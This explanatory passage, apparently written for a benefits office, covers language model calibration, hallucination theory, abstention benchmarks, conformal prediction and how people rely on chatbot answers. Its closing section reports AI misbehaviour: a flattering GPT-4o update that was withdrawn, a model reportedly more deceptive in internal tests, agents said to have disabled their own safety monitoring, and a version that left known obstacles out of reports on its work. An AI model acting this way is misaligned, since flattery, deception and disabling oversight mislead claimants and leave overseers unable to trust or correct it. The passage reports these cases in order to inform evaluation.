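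Adapting a model to a task by training a small set of additional weights often makes it overconfident. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) describes a method for correcting this, called Laplace-LoRA. It estimates how uncertain the additional weights are and averages the model's predictions over plausible values of those weights, which improves calibration.

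The office can do none of this to a commercial model, but it can correct the model's confidence figures afterwards. If answers with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, staff can read 90% as 80%. This improves calibration on similar questions. It doesn't change the AUROC as long as the answers stay in the same order of confidence, so it cannot help staff separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives every answer 90%.

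### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions that asks models for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. At its launch, models typically got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had RMS calibration errors above 80 points, according to Scale AI's official leaderboard. A wiki article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026.

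| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the RMS error can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A model's calibration error can fall without its self-assessment improving. For example, Gemini could have reached its 50-point error by claiming 96% confidence every time and getting more answers right than the launch models did. An unusually cautious model on Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard had a 34-point error with only 20.3% accuracy, so its average confidence was at most 54%.

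Models' accuracy has kept rising. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4%. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of about 34 points even if it claimed 95% confidence in every answer. Newer models will therefore probably look better calibrated whether or not they are better at recognising their mistakes.

The exam also exaggerates overconfidence, partly because its creators, like those of Google's exam of easy questions, selected questions that leading models had failed. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence will get 100 wrong. If testers keep only those 100 questions, the model's calibration error on them is 90 points.

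The other reason is mistakes in the answer key, which also distorted the agents' predictability scores in the airline customer-service tasks. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which lowered Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error from 56 to 49 points on the full exam and from 74 to 45 on the corrected questions alone. An error of 45 points is still very large, and the figures support the finding that models are overconfident on questions at the edge of their ability. But they are a poor guide to how overconfident models are on routine questions about benefits.

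### Whether models know which facts they have learned

Models can also be underconfident. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that some models contain much more knowledge than their answers suggest. The researchers wanted to help people who test financial forecasting models on past events, because a "forecast" of last year's share price is worthless if the price was in the model's training data.

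Their benchmark, published in November 2026, has 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model picks a value from a short list. In another, each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that the model is guessing. To measure accuracy, the researchers excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and gave equal weight to interest-rate rises, cuts and decisions to leave rates unchanged. Guessing would then score about 27%.

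GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but said it knew only 38% of them. When it said it did not know a fact, it was still right 61% of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, 55.51, as a guess. Telling it to answer as if on an earlier date cut the share of outcomes it claimed to know from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Two small Qwen models instead overstated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting 36% to 37% right.

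Some of GPT-5's denials may be reasonable. A person who is 60% sure of a share price would probably say they didn't know it, and picking a figure from four options is easier than recalling it. A yes-or-no statement cannot show partial confidence, so the test does not measure calibration in the usual sense. But the denials fail as a filter for facts outside the training data, which is how the researchers meant to use them.

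The greater risk to the office is a model that keeps claiming knowledge after its real knowledge has run out. Qian and colleagues estimated when each model's knowledge ended and when it stopped claiming to know things. For GPT-5, both dates fell in the third quarter of 2024, and it denied knowing any of the later facts used to measure accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for another seven quarters. These estimates depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. With a different setting, the gap for GPT-4o grew from one quarter to six.

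Every question in the benchmark names a date, which gives the model a clue that the answer may be more recent than its training data. Claimants ask what the savings limit is without naming a date such as April 2026. The office could have its software add today's date to each question, then test whether the model becomes more cautious about recent rules.

### Uncertainty in the weights

Edeling and Coveney instead consider slightly different weights that might have fitted the training data about as well as the ones training produced. If these alternatives give very different predictions for an input, the data does not determine the answer.

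Nobody can try every alternative for a network with millions of weights. The method therefore starts from the trained weights and finds the few directions in which moving them would raise the average training error most steeply. It treats the position along each direction as a bell curve with variance

σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the steepness, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing the data, and β sets how strongly the data counts. The software draws many sets of weights from these curves and runs the network with each. The spread of the predictions gives an error bar.

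In the standard approach, β grows with the number of training examples. If λ and σ₀² are both 1 and each example adds 1 to β, the variance is about 0.001 after 1,000 examples. Almost no variation then remains along the steepest directions, so the error bars are too narrow unless the method adds many other directions. Edeling and Coveney instead use the average error per example, so β does not grow and the variance in this case stays at 0.5.

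They tested the method on a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete. With three directions, its 90% error bars contained at least 90% of the held-out measurements. The standard approach reached only about 60% with 50 directions. But they used those same measurements to choose the number of directions, so a fresh set would be a stronger test.

Their third test used a small language model, with 1.6 million weights, that writes chemical formulas. Varying its weights along one direction reduced the number of valid molecules per 10,000 from 8,692 to 6,863, and varying them along three directions reduced it to 4,435. This showed how sensitive the model was to such changes, but the researchers did not expect the method to improve its calibration, which was already reasonable. They describe the method as a local estimate around one trained solution, which may miss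 quite different weights that also fit the data. They plan to apply it to language models that developers have adapted to a task. The science writer Roger Highfield, who has written with Coveney, notes in *How Science Works* (2026) that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

Large networks have many spare weights, and different settings of them can produce identical predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the weights can therefore remain uncertain even when the data has fully determined what the network does. The office only needs to know whether the answers disagree, and a wide range of possible weights does not guarantee that they do.

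### Confidence after a distribution shift

A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked, so it can change when the questions do. In the earlier example, a growing share of complicated questions lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 75%. If the model states 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated before the change and has a calibration error of 15 points afterwards. But if it states 95% for simple questions and 45% for complicated ones, matching its accuracy on each, it stays calibrated. This is a good reason to measure calibration separately for each kind of question.

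New kinds of question are harder, and some measures of confidence handle them better than others. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a classifier they trained to predict mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions. Semantic entropy avoided this problem because it doesn't learn from labelled examples. In the financial benchmark, when asked for facts beyond the point where their knowledge ended, GPT-4o said it did not know 97% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B did so only 78% of the time.

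Unknown-name features should help when a benefit has a new name. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after their models' training and found that the unknown-name features responded more often and the known-name features less often. The unknown-name features would probably not respond to a familiar benefit with a new savings limit.

If the model has no access to the new rule, all four sources of confidence fail after that kind of change, as do detectors of unfamiliar questions. Suppose the model states 95% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and, before the change, was right on 95% of every kind. After the change, it gets all 80 questions about the limit wrong but is still right on 95% of the rest. Its calibration error is 95 points on those 80 questions but only 7.6 points overall, which staff might mistake for ordinary overconfidence.

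## Setting rules for when the model should not answer

Once each answer comes with a confidence figure, the office needs a rule for which answers to send and which questions to pass to staff. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out the best rule in 1970. The machine should answer only if its most likely answer has a high enough probability of being right. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule that declines as many questions makes fewer mistakes.

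The threshold depends on the costs. On the office's scale (1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a question left to staff), sending an answer that has probability p of being right is worth on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%, the same break-even point as for the model as a whole. Staff time isn't free, though. If passing on a question costs the equivalent of 0.2 points, the model should answer whenever 4p − 3 is above −0.2, which lowers the threshold to 70%.

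### The trade-off between errors and coverage

A higher threshold means fewer mistakes but also fewer answers. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) describe this in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* as a trade-off between coverage and risk, which here is the error rate on the questions the model answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose the office's model is well calibrated and gets 10,000 questions in a month. Its confidence in its answers is 99% for 5,000 questions, 95% for 3,000, 70% for 1,000 and 50% for the last 1,000.

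| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 4,800 |
| 95% | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 7,200 |
| 70% | 9,000 | 500 | 5.6% | 7,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | 6,000 |

With a threshold of 75%, the model answers 8,000 questions, which gives the highest net value. But the office's written statement allows at most 1% of answers to be wrong, so the model could answer only 5,000, and staff would have to handle the rest. Withholding the 3,000 answers given with 95% confidence makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. Managers who don't believe that could relax the limit for most questions and keep the strict threshold for those where a mistake might stop someone from claiming.

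A threshold does not help if a model states the same confidence every time, because the curve is flat. If a model is overconfident, so that its answers with 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time, those answers pass the 75% threshold and each loses the office 0.2 points on average.

### Why a language model produces falsehoods

Language models often guess when they should decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, gives separate explanations for how falsehoods arise in pre-training and why they survive post-training.

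The explanation for pre-training links writing statements to the simpler task of judging whether they are true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. If there are E plausible falsehoods, we can say that the model accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

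share of falsehoods in what the model writes ≥ 2 · (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that they make up.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept falsehoods. The model gives each falsehood it accepts a probability above 1/E, so it must write falsehoods at least as often as it accepts them on the test. The second is to reject true statements. If rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, a calibrated model also gives them 30% of its probability. There are few true statements, and each rejected one gets at most 1/E, so they account for little of that 30% and most of it goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements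 each make up half the test.

Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid answers to errors (V/E) is tiny. A calibrated model that misjudges whether 20% of birthday statements are true will get at least 39% of birthdays wrong when it writes them.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out some answers from a pattern, but birthdays don't follow one. Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana's, three about Ben's, and one each about Carla's, Dev's and Elif's. Three of the ten statements, or 30%, give a fact that appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this percentage to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so any date it gives is a guess.

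The model may well have memorised Carla's birthday. The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many other facts never appeared at all. If s is that share and N is the number of training statements, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 · ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, 100 million statements and no miscalibration, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With 1 million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and for ten statements the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method has an error rate of little more than s, so nobody could raise the bound much.

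Like a birthday, the savings limit for a rarely claimed benefit can't be derived from other facts. A model can also fail on questions that do follow a rule, because it is bad at the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one.

### What the bound assumes

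The proof assumes that all the training statements are true. This favors the model, because real training data contains mistakes that the model may repeat. The bound for facts that appear once also assumes that these facts are independent of one another and that people ask about them in the same proportions as they appear in the training data.

The theorem's most important condition is calibration. A pre-trained model learns to imitate its training text, so it outputs "I don't know" about as rarely as the phrase appears there. If a model declines far more often, δ is large and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem therefore explains why a pre-trained model guesses, but does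 not show that a finished assistant must. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as declining, and Chow's threshold is zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who compete on these scores end up with models that guess.

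OpenAI illustrates this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. O4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but on the office's scale it would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer model −56. The older model would score higher only if a wrong answer did less than about 4% as much harm as a right one does good. Both scores are negative, so the office would do better to give such questions to staff than to either model.

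Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t, stating it in the instructions for each question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule in reverse, because the tester starts with the threshold and derives the penalty, whereas the office started with a penalty of 3 and derived a threshold of 75%. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

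Stating the target also lets the office check whether a model adjusts its caution. The office could ask the same 1,000 questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. Answers that the model gives at 75% but withholds at 90% should be right between 75% and 90% of the time.

### How strong the case against benchmarks is

The argument about scores is correct as arithmetic, but it is less certain that scoring is the main reason assistants still hallucinate. The paper does not test whether a model trained under the new scoring guesses less, and the two OpenAI models probably differ in many ways besides their willingness to decline to answer.

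*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from tests of saved versions of one model from successive stages of post-training. Training on example answers and human preferences made the model better at declining to answer in most situations. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made it worse, as the incentive argument predicts. But when a question left out necessary details, most of the drop in performance came earlier, during training on example answers. The researchers suggest that the examples included too few questions of this kind, a cause unrelated to how benchmarks are scored.

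Overcorrecting is also a risk. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's own language models, says that a model that always answers "I don't know" is not very useful either. Vempala adds that reducing the penalty for "I don't know" during pre-training might have other undesirable effects. A penalty for wrong answers also can't stop a model from giving last year's savings limit if the model is confident enough in that figure to answer despite the penalty.

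Some scoring has changed since 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that deducts a point for each wrong answer. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among the tests behind the company's main ranking. Artificial Analysis also uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with an added option to decline to answer.

### Declining when a question has no answer

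*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, contain a false assumption or depend on opinion. Others are unclear, lack necessary details or concern facts that have changed since the model's training. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight or explains why there is no definite answer.

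Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each abstained when it should have. The results ranged from nearly always on one set of unknowable questions to almost never on a medical set with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Even on mathematics, which they had trained on, they often invented information missing from the question.

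Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but failed to decline to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, giving one reasoning model more room to think made its answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less.

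Instructions that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them decline many more answerable questions. The office can add such instructions to its chatbot at no cost. They could tell it to ask for missing facts, for example when someone writes "Do I have too much in savings?" without naming a benefit or an amount. Staff should then test the chatbot with questions that each lack one necessary fact.

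The models in this study are now old, and the small language model that judged the responses agreed with people only 88% of the time. Minor differences between models therefore mean little, but the drop from reasoning training is large enough to take seriously.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Newer results are available for questions that have an answer but that a model may not have learned. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software to 36 models that had no search tools. They told the models to answer only if confident, and that declining was better than being wrong. A grading model sorted the responses into c correct, i incorrect, p partly correct and a declined. Two of the resulting measures are

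index = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a) and hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of answers that are wrong, but it leaves out correct answers. Suppose the office's model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 50 wrong and declines 50. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but only about 5% of its answers are wrong. A model with a low hallucination rate can also give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but only 16% accuracy, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly.

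A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The index has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth among their 36 models. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8.

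Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, gives Gemini 4 Carbon an index of 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 46. The table also includes approximate figures calculated from the published ones.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 59% | 68% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 5% | 22% |
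| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Claude gets more questions right, but Gemini is much better at declining to answer. On the office's scale, which sets a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, Gemini scores far higher. Claude would be the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about half the benefit of a right one.

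A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer still rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate was 14 percentage points higher, at 50%. An office that wants answers only when the model is at least 75% likely to be right could find the newer model worse. It should recalculate the published scores with its own penalty, then test the models on its own questions and score them the same way.

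Search reduces hallucinations, but a model that can search should still decline some questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which tests models in three-question conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%. On the research questions, the model with search cited a wrong or non-existent source only 7% of the time, but 29.5% of the time the source did not support what it had written. The office's chatbot might likewise link to the correct page of rules and misstate the rules.

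### Conformal prediction

A risk-coverage curve describes questions that staff have already marked. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, adds a guarantee about new questions that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The method returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses.

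Suppose the office uses a model to identify which benefit a question is about and wants the model's set of possible benefits to leave out the right one no more than 10% of the time.

1. Staff label 99 questions that nobody used to train the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right benefit. A high score means that the model did badly.
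3. The software sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new question, the set includes every benefit whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every benefit with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model assigns a new question probabilities of 60% for housing support, 25% for carer's support, 10% for disability support and 5% for something else, the set contains housing support and carer's support. The chatbot could then ask the claimant which one they mean. If the set contains only one benefit, the chatbot could answer directly.

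The 90th score is the right threshold because of how the new question's score ranks among the other 99. If all 100 questions come from the same population, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and the right benefit is in the set. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the software takes the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For an error rate of 0.1%, the office would need at least 999 cases.

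### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all questions. If self-employed claimants send 4% of the questions, the sets could contain the right benefit for only 50% of their questions and 91.7% of everyone else's. The office could fix this by calibrating separately for the self-employed, if it had enough of their questions.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the questions for which the model gives a single answer. Suppose the sets for 600 of 1,000 questions contain only one benefit. The sets may miss the right benefit for 100 of the 1,000 questions, and if all those misses are among the 600, only 83% of the single answers are right. An office that wants to limit the error rate of the answers it sends has to measure that rate directly.

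The 90% figure is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With any particular set of 99 cases, the true figure will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points, and with a set of 999 by about one.

The argument about ranks requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. This requirement is slightly weaker than the one behind ordinary testing, that cases are independent and come from the same distribution, but a distribution shift can violate either one.

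Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee when only the mix of questions changes. The software weights each calibration case by how much more common that kind of question has become. If complicated questions grow from 10% to 40% of the total, each complicated case gets a weight of 4 and each simple one a weight of 0.67. The threshold is then the smallest score for which the cases at or below it make up at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new question's own weight. A new question of a kind that was very rare in calibration has a large weight, which can make its set too wide to be useful. Staff can at least see from this that they have too little evidence about such questions.

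The office has to know or estimate how the mix of cases has changed. Reweighting also does not correct for a change in the right answers. After the April change in the savings limit, every weight would be 1 and the threshold would stay the same, so staff would have to label new calibration cases under the new rule.

### Guarantees for written answers

Researchers have adapted the method for text because a program can't list every possible paragraph the way it can list every benefit. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues used it to decide when a model should abstain. Their software measures how well several answers to the same question agree, and the model declines if agreement is too low. Calibration questions are used to set that threshold. This limits wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model is asked, including those it declines. If the limit is 1% and the model answers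 half the questions, up to 2% of its answers can be wrong.

In the same year, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed deleting doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. The software splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer contains a true claim with a score of 0.9, a false one with 0.6 and a true one with 0.5. The threshold has to be just above 0.6, which also removes the second true claim. With 99 calibration answers, the software sorts these thresholds and takes the 90th smallest. Once it deletes the claims in a new answer that score below this threshold, the answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

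The guarantee is of little use if the confidence scores are poor and the software has to delete nearly everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims. The office would also have to check that the remaining text does not mislead, because deleting a doubtful sentence about an exception could leave a general rule that is true but does not apply to the claimant.

### Giving a less specific answer

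Goren and colleagues have the model replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true, a method they call selective abstraction. For example, a model may have low confidence that the aviator Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 but high confidence that she was born in 1897. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and states its confidence in each. For any claim below a set threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, rates those too, and keeps the most specific one that passes. If none passes, it drops the claim. It then combines the remaining claims into a text.

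To measure the benefit, they redefined coverage as the share of the original information that remains. A claim carries more information if it is true of fewer people, so "born in London" counts for more than "born in England". They tested the method with five language models on two collections of questions that require long factual answers, and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia. The method gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than seven alternatives. It reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by up to 36% compared with deleting doubtful claims. This area is smaller when there are fewer errors at each level of coverage.

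Suppose the office's model is 65% confident in a figure for the savings limit. On the office's scale, sending the figure scores 0.65 − 1.05 = −0.4 points on average. The model may be 98% confident in a less specific answer, that there is a limit and it depends on the claimant's age. If managers give that answer 0.4 points when it is right and −3 when it is wrong, sending it scores about 0.33 on average, which is better than declining.

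The measure of information does not show whether the vaguer answer helps the person who asked. Someone deciding whether to claim may need the figure itself, and the reply "some people with savings qualify" would be almost no help to them. In the main experiments, the method also relies on the model's stated confidence, so it would keep an outdated figure that the model was sure of. Less specific wording is therefore most useful for points that the office's table of current limits does not cover.

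## Relying on the model in use and noticing when it changes

A chatbot that passes the office's tests can still do harm after launch if people ask it questions it cannot answer or accept answers they should have checked. Managers will be tempted to use it for new tasks, and many will judge it by the few answers they happen to have seen.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey participants how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimates. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

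People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. A small language model trained on these judgements predicted which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81. People tended to connect questions that a person would need the same expertise to answer, such as questions about chemistry and metabolism.

Language models do not always fit this pattern. Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

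A better model can therefore do worse in use. Suppose two models each get 95% of the office's simple questions right, but model A gets 20% of the complicated ones right and model B gets 60%. Staff soon notice A's mistakes and give it only the 6,000 simple questions each month. They try B on some complicated questions, and it does well enough that they give it all 10,000. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, A scores 4,800 and B only 2,400, because B loses a net 2,400 points on the complicated questions.

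Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results, where 1 is a perfect match. For users who would rely on a model when they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who required 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored 0.392. That gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse, because it is small and the researchers estimated it from 500 pairs of questions, using software to simulate people's expectations. The low scores of all eight models at the 99% threshold are more informative. They depend almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of answering those correctly.

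### How sure readers think the model is

People may also misjudge how likely a particular answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities.

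When people read the models' usual explanations, their estimates of whether an answer was right separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that was missing from the explanations. People were also too confident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions that were unusually hard for the models, which probably exaggerated the overconfidence but would not explain the gap in AUROC.

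In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became more accurate.

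But their own answers did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. A claimant who doubts the chatbot is in the same position, so an expression of doubt should come with a link to the rule or a way to reach staff.

### When people check

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of how people use AI advice. They separate doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can do any one of these without the others. Their review includes these results:

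| What the user sees | Effect |
|---|---|
| A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes | No change in how medical students used its diagnostic advice |
| An explanation of the answer | More reliance on right and wrong answers alike |
| Links to sources | Less reliance on wrong answers |
| A description of where the model tends to fail | More errors found, and better decisions about when to rely on the model, in three kinds of task |

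Sources help because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both made checking quicker, but it linked the explanations to poorer detection of errors. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), how a system displays uncertainty also affects how much people check. When the system showed uncertainty for the answer as a whole, people looked outside the tool more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, which is what a designer would want.

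Some measures only make people rely less on the model in general. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which a disclaimer, highlighting of doubtful words and an indirectly stated answer all reduced overreliance in some conditions, but mostly failed to help people tell good advice from bad. Results also depend on the user. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more did worse and people who knew more about chatbots did better.

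A general warning on the office's website would therefore do little. The office is more likely to help people if it puts a note beside the chatbot's answers on self-employment, warning that they are often wrong and linking to the rule.

The office should also test whether claimants reach the right conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues cite a medical trial with 1,298 people. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used their usual resources.

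### Benefits advisers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the office's situation. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers set in advance how many suggestions were right.

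| Accuracy of the suggestions | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the questions they found easiest. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. They would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion from the best chatbots, and on the hardest questions they reached only 65% even when every suggestion was right. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

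The caseworkers were asked not to look anything up, so staff who can check the rules should do better. But the office cannot assume that staff who approve each draft will correct the chatbot's mistakes without adding new ones.

### What can change after the launch

The supplier may change the model. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it. The company had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A flattering chatbot could be dangerous in a benefits office, where claimants often ask it to confirm that they qualify. Newer versions can also be worse in other ways. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. The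 system card for the next version, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that that version was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

Published scores are a poor substitute for the office's own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed some of GPT-6 Astra's published results after the launch. Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the documentation for one hallucination test omitted the number of questions, which is needed to calculate a margin of error.

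A model that stays the same may become outdated when the rules change. In Full Fact's ten-week test, chatbots quoted an asylum support rate that was more than a year out of date.

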